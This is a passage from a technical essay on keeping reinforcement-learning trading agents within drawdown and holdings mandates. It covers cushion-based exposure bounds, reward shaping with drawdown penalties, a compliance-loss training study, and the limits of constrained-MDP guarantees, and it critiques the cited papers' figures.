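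Cont and Tankov also note that thin trading can cause jumps, because the price moves sharply when there are few buyers. For a small company's shares or a minor cryptocurrency, g should therefore include the discount at which the agent could sell.

### A theorem for several assets

*On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) extends the bound to portfolios of several assets and includes trading costs. Hsieh assumes that the agent trades a fixed number of times and chooses its positions knowing only past returns and a bounded set that contains every possible combination of returns for the next step. Costs are proportional to the size of the positions and represent fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The safety result holds regardless of how likely each combination is or whether one day's returns affect the next.

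The theorem is that a set of positions keeps the account at or above its floor, whatever happens in the next step, if and only if

worst-case loss + trading cost ≤ cushion

The worst case is the worst combination of returns, and the loss can be smaller than the sum of each asset's worst loss. Suppose an account holds 100 in shares that can lose up to 10 in a day and 100 in bonds that can lose up to 5. Based on these figures alone, the agent has to allow for a loss of 15. If the two together can lose at most 11 in a day, a cushion of 11 plus costs is enough, but the agent then depends on bonds continuing to lose little when shares fall.

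Hsieh also proves that every safe set of positions equals the cushion multiplied by a member of a fixed set, which depends only on the possible returns and on costs. The proof assumes that every position can lose money in at least one outcome. A learning agent could use any rule to choose from the fixed set. If it multiplies its choice by the cushion to get its positions, the limit holds for every combination of returns that the developer allowed for. For example, the agent could raise its multiple in calm markets and lower it in turbulent ones. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) studies such time-varying multiples for fixed floors. Hsieh relates his approach to control barrier functions, which keep a machine in a safe region by restricting its control inputs.

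To find the best safe policy, Hsieh also assumes that returns are independent from step to step. The best choice at each step then depends only on the ratio W/M and the number of steps remaining. One can compute the policy backwards from the last step, finding the best choice at each step given that all later choices will be optimal. This policy has the highest expected final wealth of all policies certain to respect the limit.

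He compares this policy with one that holds a constant share of wealth in each asset. To be safe over N steps, the constant-share policy must survive N worst days in a row without cutting its leverage, so

f·g ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^(1/N)

if we leave costs aside. With d = 20% and g = 10%, f can be at most 0.11 over a month of 21 trading days and 0.009 over a year of 252. The cushion rule allows f = 2.0 at the start of either period. Hsieh proves that the best cushion policy never has a lower expected return than a safe constant-share policy, and has a strictly higher one over two or more steps whenever the constant-share policy expects a profit after costs. The mathematics is sound, but over a year the competitor is almost entirely in cash.

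The paper's simulation uses an S&P 500 fund (SPY) and a fund of long-term US Treasury bonds (TLT). Hsieh took 2,910 daily pairs of returns from January 2015 to July 2026, treated each pair as equally likely, and drew 300,000 simulated paths for each case. He tested horizons of 21, 63 and 252 days with drawdown limits of up to 60%, and charged costs of 0.005% per asset per day. At every limit above zero, the cushion policy had a higher estimated expected return than the best safe constant-share policy. For the two shorter horizons, a nearly constant multiple of the cushion was enough to achieve this.

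These simulations can't test the guarantee, because the paths consist of the same 2,910 days that define the worst case. The sample includes March 2020 but not October 1987. The policy also maximises expected wealth, which leads to the kind of overbetting described earlier. At the last step, it takes the largest position the safety condition allows whenever any position has a positive expected return after costs.

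### Stuck near the floor

The rule that protects the floor also makes losses hard to recover. With the Kelly multiple of 1.5, an account that has fallen from 100 to 81, one point above its floor, has an exposure of 1.5, so a 10% rise in the price earns 0.15. The price would have to rise to more than seven times its current level to bring the account back to 100.

A higher multiple recovers faster when prices rise smoothly, but it also makes ordinary fluctuations shrink the cushion over time. Below the peak, the cushion behaves like a small account whose leverage equals the multiple, so the earlier growth formula applies. With a multiple of 10, which the bound permits when g = 10%, growth is 10 × 6% − 100 × 4%/2 = −140% a year in logarithmic terms. A typical cushion then loses about three-quarters of its value in a year, even though μ is positive. Any multiple above 3, twice the Kelly fraction,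 gradually brings the account down to its floor. An agent that always uses the largest multiple the bound permits will probably stay within its mandate but end up holding almost entirely cash.

In the Tesla test, Hsieh and Barmish noticed that the amount invested fell to zero when drawdown hit the limit, much as with a stop-loss. *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (Hsieh, 2023) tested a similar rule with a 10% limit on a world share fund from January 2020 to September 2022. The account lost 8.4%, while an investor who held the fund throughout would have gained 10.6%, after a drawdown of 34%.

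Holders of Canadian CPPI notes had the same trouble with real money. According to *Volatility and falling markets force Canadian CPPI notes to cash out* (*Risk.net*), these products move entirely into the safe asset when they hit a trigger, and some can never buy risky assets again. Many cashed out in June 2008. More hit their triggers later that year, and on 1 December TD Securities sent notices to investors in six notes that were less than a year old. Investors with years left until maturity then held what amounted to a low-yielding bond.

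*On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* describes the usual CPPI rule for a breach. The investor puts everything into the safe asset until the end of the term, which makes the loss permanent.

The agent also has to sell when prices are falling. Suppose its equity is at a peak of 100, it holds a position of 200 with a multiple of 10, and the price drops by 2%. Equity is now 96, the cushion is 16 and the target exposure is 160, so the agent must sell 36 of its remaining 196. If this sale pushes the price down by another 0.5%, the 160 it kept loses 0.8, the cushion shrinks to 15.2, and the agent has to sell about 7 more. Other investors with the same rule would be selling at the same time. Neither the guarantees above nor Hsieh's proportional costs include this effect, so a developer has to add the expected price impact to g.

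### Restarts and bought protection

Hsieh's remedy in the 2023 paper is to restart when drawdown reaches 90% of the limit (9% for a limit of 10%). The agent resets its measured drawdown to zero and starts again from the current value. It also shrinks its positions by a factor that gets smaller as the test goes on. In the test on the world share fund, the account with restarts gained 21.0%, twice as much as the fund. Restarting also did better in a test on Bitcoin with trading costs of 0.1%.

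However, a restart weakens the guarantee. An account that restarts at 91 has a new floor of 81.9. If it falls to 82.8 and restarts again, the floor drops to 74.5, so after two restarts it may lose 25.5% from its original peak despite the 10% limit. Hsieh lists the maximum drawdown with restarts as 10%, presumably measured from the reset peaks. The share test also covers a crash with a quick recovery, which suits a rule that buys again after a loss. In a long decline, each restart would lead to another loss. A client may well prefer a restart to an account that sits in cash for years, but the mandate has to specify in advance that restarts are allowed and how many.

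An agent can use options to stay invested without changing the limit. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a set price, however far the market has fallen. If an agent buys an index at 100 and a one-month put at 90 for 0.25, the most it can lose in the month is 10.25 per 100 of exposure. The contract now determines g, which would otherwise be estimated from past prices. If the agent also waits until the put expires before adjusting its position, the bound at the peak is f = 0.2/0.1025 = 1.95. A jump of 23% or 50% then can't break the floor, provided the seller of the option can pay.

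The drawback is the premium, which in this example comes to 3% a year, half the expected excess return. Options also usually cost more after a fall, when the agent has the least cushion to pay for them. *Protecting Portfolio Value* (2017), an article by the asset manager PIMCO published by Advisor Perspectives, preferred such hedges to CPPI because they let the portfolio stay fully invested, and noted that stock-market volatility was low at the time. It calculated that a hypothetical CPPI strategy would have lagged the S&P 500 for several years after the 2008 crisis. PIMCO sells this kind of hedging, so it had an interest in the comparison.

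Protection can also cover only the jumps. Cont and Tankov describe "crash notes", which some CPPI managers issued to outside investors. The notes paid above-usual interest each quarter as long as the portfolio didn't drop by more than, say, 5%. If it did, the investors got back only part of their money, and the manager could use the rest to cover the gap below the floor. In the published version of their paper, Cont and Tankov (2009) also study how to hedge a CPPI strategy's losses with options.

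An agent that imitates a put option by trading the index, as some portfolio insurers do, gets no such protection. It has to sell as prices fall, as it would under the cushion rule, and if they jump down, it has no time to sell. Balder and colleagues add that it must estimate the volatility to know how much to sell, which a plain cushion rule doesn't require.

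## Can penalties during training teach an agent its mandate?

Penalties during training can make breaches much rarer but haven't eliminated them. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six limits on holdings. Agents that learned from returns alone broke at least one limit on nearly every day. Agents trained with a penalty in the reward did so on a third of days, and those trained with a more direct method did so on about one day in 20. A simple allocation rule that needed no training never broke a limit.

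Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer what an agent learns. In trading, it grew out of attempts to reward return relative to risk.

### Ratios of return to risk

The Sharpe ratio describes a whole trading history, whereas an agent needs a reward after every step. Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, therefore used the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return R changes the ratio:

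(m₂(R − m₁) − ½m₁(R² − m₂)) / (m₂ − m₁²)^(3/2)

Here m₁ is a moving average of past returns and m₂ a moving average of their squares. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, points out that this reward is highest at R = m₂/m₁ and declines for larger gains. For a trader who averages 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the reward peaks at a return of 2.6%, and a gain of 5% receives the same reward as a gain of 0.2%.

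Saffell's alternative replaces the standard deviation with the downside deviation v, the square root of the average squared loss, where gains count as zero. The reward for each step becomes

(R − ½m₁)/v − m₁·min(R, 0)²/(2v³)

The second term applies only to losses, so a larger gain always earns more. But before costs, this ratio gives the agent no more reason than the Sharpe ratio to choose low leverage.

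A third ratio, the Sterling ratio, divides the annualised average return by the maximum drawdown, the largest drawdown over some period. Saffell found minimising drawdowns "somewhat cumbersome" and kept to downside deviation, citing earlier work in which the ratio based on it closely followed the Sterling ratio. Maximum drawdown is hard to minimise partly because it changes only when the account falls further below its peak than ever before, so the agent learns nothing about it from most steps.

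Almahdi and Yang (2017), in *An adaptive portfolio trading system*, got round this by using the expected maximum drawdown. Their reward is a version of the Calmar ratio:

average return / E(maximum drawdown)

If a portfolio's value follows a continuous random walk, its expected maximum drawdown is a smooth function of average return, volatility and horizon, so a learning algorithm can calculate how changing its parameters affects that drawdown. With no trend, the expected maximum drawdown over T years is about 1.25σ√T, where σ is annual volatility, or 25% for one year at σ = 20%. *An adaptive portfolio trading system* reports that a reward based on expected maximum drawdown produced a better portfolio than the Sharpe ratio did over five years of trading exchange-traded funds.

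An account can have a good Calmar ratio and still exceed its drawdown limit, though. One that earns 8% with a maximum drawdown of 10% has the same ratio as one that earns 24% with a maximum drawdown of 30%. And because expected drawdown is an average, an agent that reduces it to exactly 20% will still exceed a 20% limit on many individual paths.

These early systems controlled position size outside the reward. Moody and Saffell's trader could stay neutral, or go long or short by a fixed amount. Almahdi and Yang's system used a fixed formula to turn the agent's signals into portfolio weights, according to *An Automated Portfolio Trading System with Feature Preprocessing and Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A follow-up, *A constrained portfolio trading system using particle swarm algorithm*, used a separate search method to handle the portfolio constraints.

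### Composite rewards and drawdown penalties

More recent rewards add several measures together. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose

reward = w₁(annualised return) − w₂(downside deviation) + w₃(differential return) + w₄(Treynor ratio)

The last two terms each divide a return by beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to market movements. The differential return uses the average return above a benchmark, and the Treynor ratio uses the annualised return above the interest rate. The developer chooses the four weights, for example by training an agent with each of many combinations.

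Srivastava and colleagues write that a larger downside deviation indicates greater drawdowns, but drawdown also depends on the order of returns. Twenty days of −1% followed by twenty days of +1% produce a drawdown of 18.2%. If the same forty returns alternate, the largest drawdown is 1.2%, although the downside deviation is the same. Dividing by beta can also distort the reward. The paper assumes that beta stays above about 0.3, yet its agent can take short and neutral positions, which may bring beta so close to zero that a small profit earns a very large reward.

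Other designs penalise drawdown itself. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) subtracts η(ΔD)² from the differential Sharpe ratio, where ΔD is the rise in drawdown since the last step, or zero if drawdown fell. Because the rise is squared at each step, slow losses are penalised less than sudden ones. A drawdown that reaches 10% in one day incurs a penalty of 0.01η, but one that gets there in ten daily steps of one percentage point incurs only 0.001η in total.

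In *PPO-HRAP* the speed of the fall makes no difference, because the penalty is λΔD, with

λ = 0.05(1 + 0.5z)

where z measures how far the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, is above its average for the past year, in standard deviations. At z = 0, a drawdown of 10% costs 0.5%, once, on top of the 10% the account has already lost. The penalty therefore makes losses only about a twentieth more costly to the agent, and at z = −2 it disappears.

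The *PPO-HRAP* agent had a maximum drawdown of 18.5% on an S&P 500 fund from 2020 to 2022, compared with 34.1% for buying and holding the fund. But 60% of each position came from a fixed rule that reduces exposure in falling or volatile markets, so the penalty may have contributed little to this result.

### A penalty sets a price

The size of the penalty determines how much expected profit makes a drawdown worthwhile. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, the daily penalty is 0.1 × D², where D is the drawdown. If profit counts as a share of the account, the penalty is 10 basis points a day at a 10% drawdown and 40 at a 20% drawdown (a basis point is 0.01%). A policy that stays at a 20% drawdown therefore scores higher than one that avoids drawdowns, as long as it earns over 40 basis points a day more. As with *PPO-HRAP*, the penalty has no special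 rule for crossing the mandate's limit.

A penalty of 40 basis points a day is large compared with ordinary returns. At μ = 6% a year, an exposure of f = 1 earns about 2.4 basis points a day, so it would take f = 17 to cover the penalty. However, the agent weighs the penalty against the profits it made in training. If it has memorised a pattern in past prices that earned 50 basis points a day, the penalty won't stop it from trading that pattern at a 20% drawdown, even if the pattern never recurs.

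The coefficient of 0.1 is also hard to interpret without the units of profit. The formula as printed multiplies profit by an additional factor of 0.0001. If profit is a fraction of starting capital, a 10% drawdown would reduce the reward each day by as much as a loss of ten times that capital. If profit is in dollars, the drawdown would reduce the reward by only as much as a $10 loss each day, whatever the size of the account.

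The penalised agent's maximum drawdown in the test from 2019 to 2023 was 42.5%, larger than the 36.7% of an equal-weight portfolio of the same shares. The penalty as printed can't have had its intended effect. One likely reason is that the agent observes its cash, holdings and share prices but not the running peak M, on which the penalty depends.

A daily penalty on drawdown can even encourage risk-taking after a loss. Suppose an agent makes a final one-day trade and then holds cash for 20 days while the penalty continues. Each point it recovers in that trade lowers the penalty on all 20 days, and the reduction is larger when the drawdown is deeper. With μ = 6% and σ = 20%, its best exposure is f = 0.58 at a 10% drawdown and 0.84 at a 20% drawdown. The cushion rule for a 20% limit would cut exposure from 0.17 to zero over the same range. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* predicts that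 its penalty will push the agent harder to reduce exposure as losses deepen, but in this example the penalty pushes the agent to take more exposure.

Potential-based reward shaping gives every state a value, Φ, and adds the change in Φ to each reward. If Φ is −cD, where D is the drawdown, the agent loses c in reward for each unit of drawdown and gets it back when the account recovers, so the total adjustment depends only on the drawdown at the start and end. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used this method in a simulated game between a broker and a trader, and notes that it changes the learning signal without changing the ranking of policies. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so it isn't clear that the shaping helped.

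This kind of shaping is safe to add because it doesn't change the best policy, but for the same reason it can't impose a limit that the original reward lacks. A drawdown penalty has to change the best policy, and the developer needs to find a weight that changes it by the right amount.

### Why developers can't simply raise the price

A developer could raise the penalty until it outweighs any plausible profit. The agent may then give up most of its return, and a penalty that suits one market may have no effect in another. A baseline agent in *PPO-HRAP* had both problems. Its reward was the logarithmic return minus a fixed multiple of drawdown. In one run on the S&P 500 fund, its maximum drawdown was 9.5%, but it returned 5.9% over three years, a third of what the fund earned. On funds that track the Nasdaq-100 and the Dow Jones index, its results were identical to holding the fund, with drawdowns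 of 35.6% and 37.1%.

In repeated runs on the S&P 500 fund, the baseline's maximum drawdown averaged 35.5% over five seeds (the random starting points for training), with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The single run with the 9.5% drawdown used one of those five seeds, but five results with that average and spread can't include a value that low. The two sets of results therefore can't describe the same agent, and the 9.5% is weak evidence that a fixed penalty controls drawdown.

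Adding more penalties doesn't reliably help. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) built a reward with 11 components for trading euros against dollars. As the penalties were switched on in stages, performance sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The agent with the full reward earned 57% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.765. Saidd measured all results on the training data, so they show how penalties interact during learning but not whether the agent would comply with its mandate later. Saidd notes that penalties for drawdown or heavy borrowing generally change which policy is best, and concludes that developers have to test each component separately.

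### Training on the probability of compliance

Yıldız and colleagues tried a different approach for limits on holdings. Whether a portfolio satisfies such a limit depends only on its weights, so a developer can calculate how to change them to comply without needing the agent to learn this from rewards.

Their agent divides its money daily among ten exchange-traded funds, of which five hold shares, three hold bonds, and two track gold and silver. A statistical model labels each day as a bull market, a bear market or a crisis, using only information available by then. Six rules apply, and their thresholds change with the label:

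| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concentration H | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Minimum in shares | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Maximum in shares | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Minimum in bonds | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Maximum in bonds | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Minimum in commodities | 0% | 5% | 15% |

No fixed portfolio can satisfy all three columns, because shares must make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis. The agent therefore has to move money when the label changes.

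The method adds a term to PPO's training objective. For each rule, it computes the slack, the distance by which the portfolio satisfies the rule, which is negative in a breach. It then turns the slack into a score between 0 and 1:

score = S(50 × min(slack, 0.02)) / S(1), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In a bear market, for example, a portfolio with 48% or less in shares scores 1 on the 50% cap. The score falls to 0.68 at exactly 50%, 0.10 at 55%, and 0.009 at 60%. Multiplying the six scores gives an estimate of how likely the portfolio is to satisfy the whole mandate. This smooth estimate replaces a yes-or-no test, which would not show the algorithm which way to move.

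During training the policy chooses actions with some randomness. At each state the method draws eight allocations from the current policy, averages their estimates to get P̂, and minimises

PPO loss − λ·log P̂

where λ is the weight on compliance. The algorithm can calculate directly how each parameter of the policy affects P̂. A penalty in the reward reaches the policy less directly, since the algorithm has to work out from noisy daily returns which allocations led to it. The agent could also raise P̂ by varying its actions less, which would stop it from exploring, so the added term may change only its average action.

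The method's objective is a weighted sum with a finite λ, so in principle a large enough expected profit can outweigh a breach, even though Yıldız and colleagues present the method as an alternative to trading off breaches against return. Its practical advantages are that the penalty rises steeply with the size of the breach and that the agent gets a clear signal about how to avoid it.

### Breaches in the test period

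The researchers trained on data from June 2005 to the end of 2020 and tested from January 2021 to May 2026. They ran each learning method with five seeds. In the test, nothing corrected the agent's allocations, and the agent always took its average action. The table gives averages over the seeds, and its bottom two rows show portfolios that involve no learning. The Sharpe ratios use an interest rate of zero.

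| Strategy | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, without the market label | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 | 32.2% |
| PPO, with the market label | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.69 | 29.4% |
| PPO, penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| PPO, added loss, λ = 0.10 | 6.0% | 14.9% | 42.1% | 0.63 | 24.8% |
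| PPO, added loss, λ = 0.15 | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 | 25.4% |
| Rule-following allocator | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 21.1% |
| Equal weights | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 | 20.2% |

Telling the agent which kind of market it was in didn't help by itself. The unconstrained agent with the label raised its allocation to shares from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises. The agents trained with the added loss term reduced theirs, from 49% in bull markets to 38% in bear markets and 23% in crises.

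The added loss reduced breaches by 28.6 percentage points compared with the reward penalty. That difference is large relative to the variation between seeds, but the comparison somewhat favours the added loss, because the researchers report results for it at six weights and for the reward penalty at only one, 0.1. With the added loss at its lowest weight, 0.01, breaches still occurred on 22.9% of days, so the reward penalty might also have improved on its 33.4% at a different weight.

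Raising λ reduced breaches to about 7% of days near λ = 0.03, after which they levelled off at around 5%. If the agent were still accepting breaches for profit, a higher λ should have reduced them further, so the remaining ones probably have another cause. They were fairly small, with a median of 4.6 percentage points beyond the limit, compared with roughly 20 for the unconstrained agents.

Many of the breaches followed a change in the market label. The agent was slow to buy shares again when a bull market returned and slow to sell them when a crisis began. At λ = 0.10, it was in breach on 25.6% of the first three days of a crisis and on 12.4% of later crisis days. The delay is more likely to come from the policy than from the model that labels the market. The policy takes in the current day and the previous five, so just after a change its input still contains mostly old labels. Yıldız and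 colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis breaches to delay in the labelling model, but the same label sets the thresholds and goes to the agent, and the rule-following allocator also used it and never breached.

The crisis figures are also uncertain. The test period contained only 97 crisis days, and the standard deviation between seeds was 22 percentage points at λ = 0.15 and 15 at λ = 0.10. There is no good evidence that the higher weight caused more crisis breaches.

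A breach rate of 4.8%, or about twelve days a year, is still far too high for a mandate that permits no active breaches. The researchers consider it essential in production to check each allocation before it reaches the market, and suggest that with their training, such an action filter would make fewer and smaller corrections.

### A simple rule did better

The rule-following allocator starts from equal weights and, if these break a rule, moves to a nearby allocation that satisfies all six rules. In both bull and bear markets it holds 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% commodities, changing this mix only in a crisis. It had no breaches, and it had a higher Sharpe ratio (0.80 compared with 0.60), a higher return and a smaller maximum drawdown than the agent that breached least.

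It is hard to blame the agent's low return on the mandate, because the allocator obeyed the same rules every day and earned 58.1%, against the agent's 39.8%. Yıldız and colleagues explain that the rules restricted shares at a time when shares did well, which accounts for part of the agent's gap to the unconstrained agents.

The agent seems to have learned little about which funds to hold. According to the researchers, it explored so much at random in training that it never developed clear preferences among funds of the same type. Better optimisation might not have helped either. Choosing the allocation with the best Sharpe ratio in the training data for each kind of market, subject to the rules, returned only 31.0% in the test period.

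An equal-weight portfolio, which ignores the mandate, breached it on only 7.2% of days, all of them in crises. The agent's overall breach rate of 4.8% or 6.0% is therefore less impressive than it looks next to unconstrained agents. The agent's advantage was in crises, when it breached on 15% or 25% of days and the equal-weight portfolio breached every day.

### Complying without reacting

Under an earlier version of the mandate, the agents complied but hardly changed their portfolios when the market label changed. The permitted ranges overlapped, so one portfolio could satisfy the rules in every kind of market. For example, if shares may make up 40% to 80% of the portfolio in a bull market and 20% to 50% in a crisis, an agent can hold 45% throughout and ignore the label. Yıldız and colleagues call this the safe-harbor effect.

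They tested it by training agents on four sets of rules with increasing overlap. The agents' average allocation to shares differed between markets by 26 percentage points with the least overlap, but by only 1 point with the most. Breaches fell as overlap increased, from 4.8% of days to 4.2%, 0.33% and finally none. Ranking the agents by breaches alone would therefore favour those that had stopped reacting to the market.

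Such an agent complies with the mandate as written, but a client who expects it to sell shares in a crisis will be disappointed, and a compliance report won't show the problem in advance. Before training, the drafters can check whether any single portfolio satisfies all the rules. If one does and the drafters want the agent to react, they have to narrow the ranges until none overlap.

### Holdings rules and the drawdown that remained

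The study covers one set of funds, one mandate and one test period, and it sets trading costs to zero. Its agents can't borrow or sell short, so the study provides no evidence on whether training can teach a leverage limit. The result also applies only when the agent takes its average action. The agent breaches its mandate more often if its actions stay as random as they were in training.

None of the six rules limits drawdown. The agent with the fewest breaches had a maximum drawdown of 25.4%, the same as an S&P 500 fund held throughout. The agent with the reward penalty broke the rules about seven times as often but had a slightly smaller maximum drawdown of 22.9%. Bonds and shares both fell in 2022, so a minimum holding of bonds offered little protection.

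The added loss can't include a drawdown limit directly, because it uses only the portfolio's weights. A developer could instead add the cushion rule's exposure bound as a seventh rule, with a threshold that changes with the account's value. Yıldız and colleagues mention thresholds that vary with the state as a possible extension but didn't test them. Their agent would also need to be able to hold cash, because the bound drops below 1 as the account nears its floor, and an agent that must stay fully invested has an exposure of 1.

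## What does constrained optimisation guarantee?

Constrained optimisation usually guarantees only that the average number of breaches stays within a budget, and only in the simulator once training has settled. Any single account may still breach its mandate. The developer sets the budget, and the algorithm searches for a penalty per breach that keeps the average within it. With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses the penalty and finds out later how many breaches result.

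### A separate budget for breaches

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Besides a reward, the agent incurs a cost at each step, and the total cost has a budget b. In trading, the cost might be 1 on a day when the account breaks a limit and 0 on any other day. The problem is then to

maximise J_reward subject to J_cost ≤ b

where J_reward is the expected total reward and J_cost the expected total cost. Both are averages over all the runs that a policy could produce.

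Most versions of constrained optimisation discount costs as well as rewards, so an agent can use less of its cost budget by delaying a breach. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) develops a method for limiting the average cost per step, which suits an investment mandate better because every day has the same weight.

To solve the problem, most algorithms turn it into a Lagrangian, a single score that combines the reward and the constraint:

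max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_reward − λ(J_cost − b)

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers a policy's score. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sauté RL* why the two problems are equivalent. If a policy is over budget, raising λ without limit drives its score to minus infinity. If it is within budget, its score is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's expected reward. The policy with the highest minimum score is therefore the one with the highest expected reward within the budget.

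Letting the algorithm set the penalty for breaking a constraint avoids the difficulty of choosing a fixed one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot left the safe area far too often, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

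### One training cycle

A training cycle begins with the agent trading a batch of simulated episodes under its current policy. One critic learns from them to predict future reward, and another learns to predict future cost. The algorithm computes an advantage from each critic and updates the policy, for example with PPO, using

Â_reward − λ·Â_cost

It then averages the cost over the batch and updates the multiplier:

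λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_cost − b))

where α is a step size. Breaches above the budget raise λ, and unused budget lowers it.

In a simplified example, an agent is allowed to breach its limit on 5% of days. The multiplier λ starts at zero and rises by 0.2 for each percentage point over that budget. If λ stayed fixed, the agent would eventually breach on 20 − 5λ percent of days, or never if that number is negative. Each round of training moves the agent only halfway from its current breach rate to that eventual rate.

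| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Days in breach (%) | 20 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The correct value of λ is 3, but λ overshoots it. After round 2, breaches are still slightly above 5%, so λ rises again even though it is already too high. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls for several rounds, and breaches climb back above 5%. The swings shrink in this example, but they can last much longer with a larger step size or an agent that adapts more slowly.

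Achiam and colleagues saw such swings in their robot experiments. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simple agent within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. A trading agent that discovers a profitable leveraged strategy late in training could exceed its limit in the same way. Sootla and colleagues also tried a more elaborate controller for λ, which made training steadier but left the final policies about as safe as before.

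Developers mostly train in a simulator, where breaches lose no client money. The swings still matter because training has to stop at some round, and an agent saved in round 8 breaches more often than its budget allows. They matter more if the agent keeps learning in the live market. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) measures the harm in that case by cost regret, the sum of expected violations over all of training.

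### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, tries to keep the agent within budget at every update. It calculates a new price each time instead of adjusting the old one. Each update looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage that satisfies two conditions:

J_cost(current policy) + estimated change in J_cost ≤ b

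average distance between the new and current policies ≤ δ

The distance measures how much the action probabilities change, so δ sets the size of the trust region. The algorithm estimates the change in cost from episodes simulated with the current policy. This estimate is accurate for small updates and gets worse for larger ones, which is why CPO needs the second condition.

Achiam and colleagues prove that, after such an update,

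J_cost(new policy) ≤ b + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest effect, in any state, that a single action by the new policy has on expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If a breach costs 1 a day, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, and a 5% budget corresponds to b = 5. The bound then exceeds 100 once ε reaches 0.07, so it may provide no useful guarantee.

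The bound also covers only the expected cost. It doesn't limit the cost of the worst run, or the cost in a market that differs from the simulator. It assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, but in practice CPO uses approximations and samples, which introduce errors. When these errors take the agent over its cost limit, a recovery step reduces cost and ignores reward until the agent is back within the limit.

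In the experiments, CPO did better than this weak bound suggests. It held average cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest. For most of these results, Achiam and colleagues improved safety by adding the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the constrained cost. A trading version could add the predicted chance of reaching the drawdown floor within the next few days. None of the tasks involved a market, though, and the robots could practise in an accurate simulator of their environment.

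### A coin toss that meets the budget

An agent can meet its breach budget on average while half of its one-year runs breach twice as often as the budget allows. Suppose the budget allows breaches on 5% of trading days. Policy A earns 6% a year and never breaches, while policy B earns 10% and breaches on 10% of days. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each year to choose between them, it earns 8% and breaches on 5% of days on average. It therefore satisfies the constraint and earns more than A, but half of its one-year runs are in breach on about 25 trading days and the rest have no breaches.

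If A and B are the only policies available, no other mix earns more within the budget. The agent could instead toss the coin every morning, which would give nearly every account about 13 breach days a year. That would suit a client better, but the expected profit and cost are the same, so it is no better by the CMDP's criteria.

Lagrangian training may not find the mix. With returns and breaches in percentage points, A scores 6 + 5λ and B scores 10 − 5λ, so B scores higher when λ is below 0.4 and A scores higher when it is above. Training B raises λ until A does better, and training A then lowers λ until B does better. The multiplier can oscillate around 0.4 indefinitely, so the developer deploys whichever policy training stopped at.

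Sootla and colleagues found something similar with a simulated double pendulum. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others, so the starting position had the same effect as the coin. The agents' average cost met the limit, but individual runs varied widely, and some looked like those of an unconstrained agent.

The state of the economy could have this effect in a market. The equal-weight portfolio in the test by Yıldız and colleagues would have met a budget of 8%, even though it broke the mandate on every crisis day, when the client most needs the limits to hold.

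A developer could set the budget to zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that practically no run has a breach. But the update can then never lower λ, and a few accidental breaches early in training may leave λ so high that the agent doesn't trade. A zero budget also weakens the theory. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (Hu, Pesenti and Shi, 2026) proves that a portfolio problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value under a "Slater-type" condition. Such a condition normally requires a strategy that keeps the average cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero. Simulation can't confirm that a policy meets a zero budget either, because 1,000 runs without a breach are consistent with a true breach rate of up to 0.3%.

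### Averages, tails and every path

Stricter constraints rule out the yearly coin toss, but each still leaves something unprotected. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run exceeds some level of cost. For a cost with mean m and variance v, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(cost ≥ m + k) ≤ v / (v + k²)

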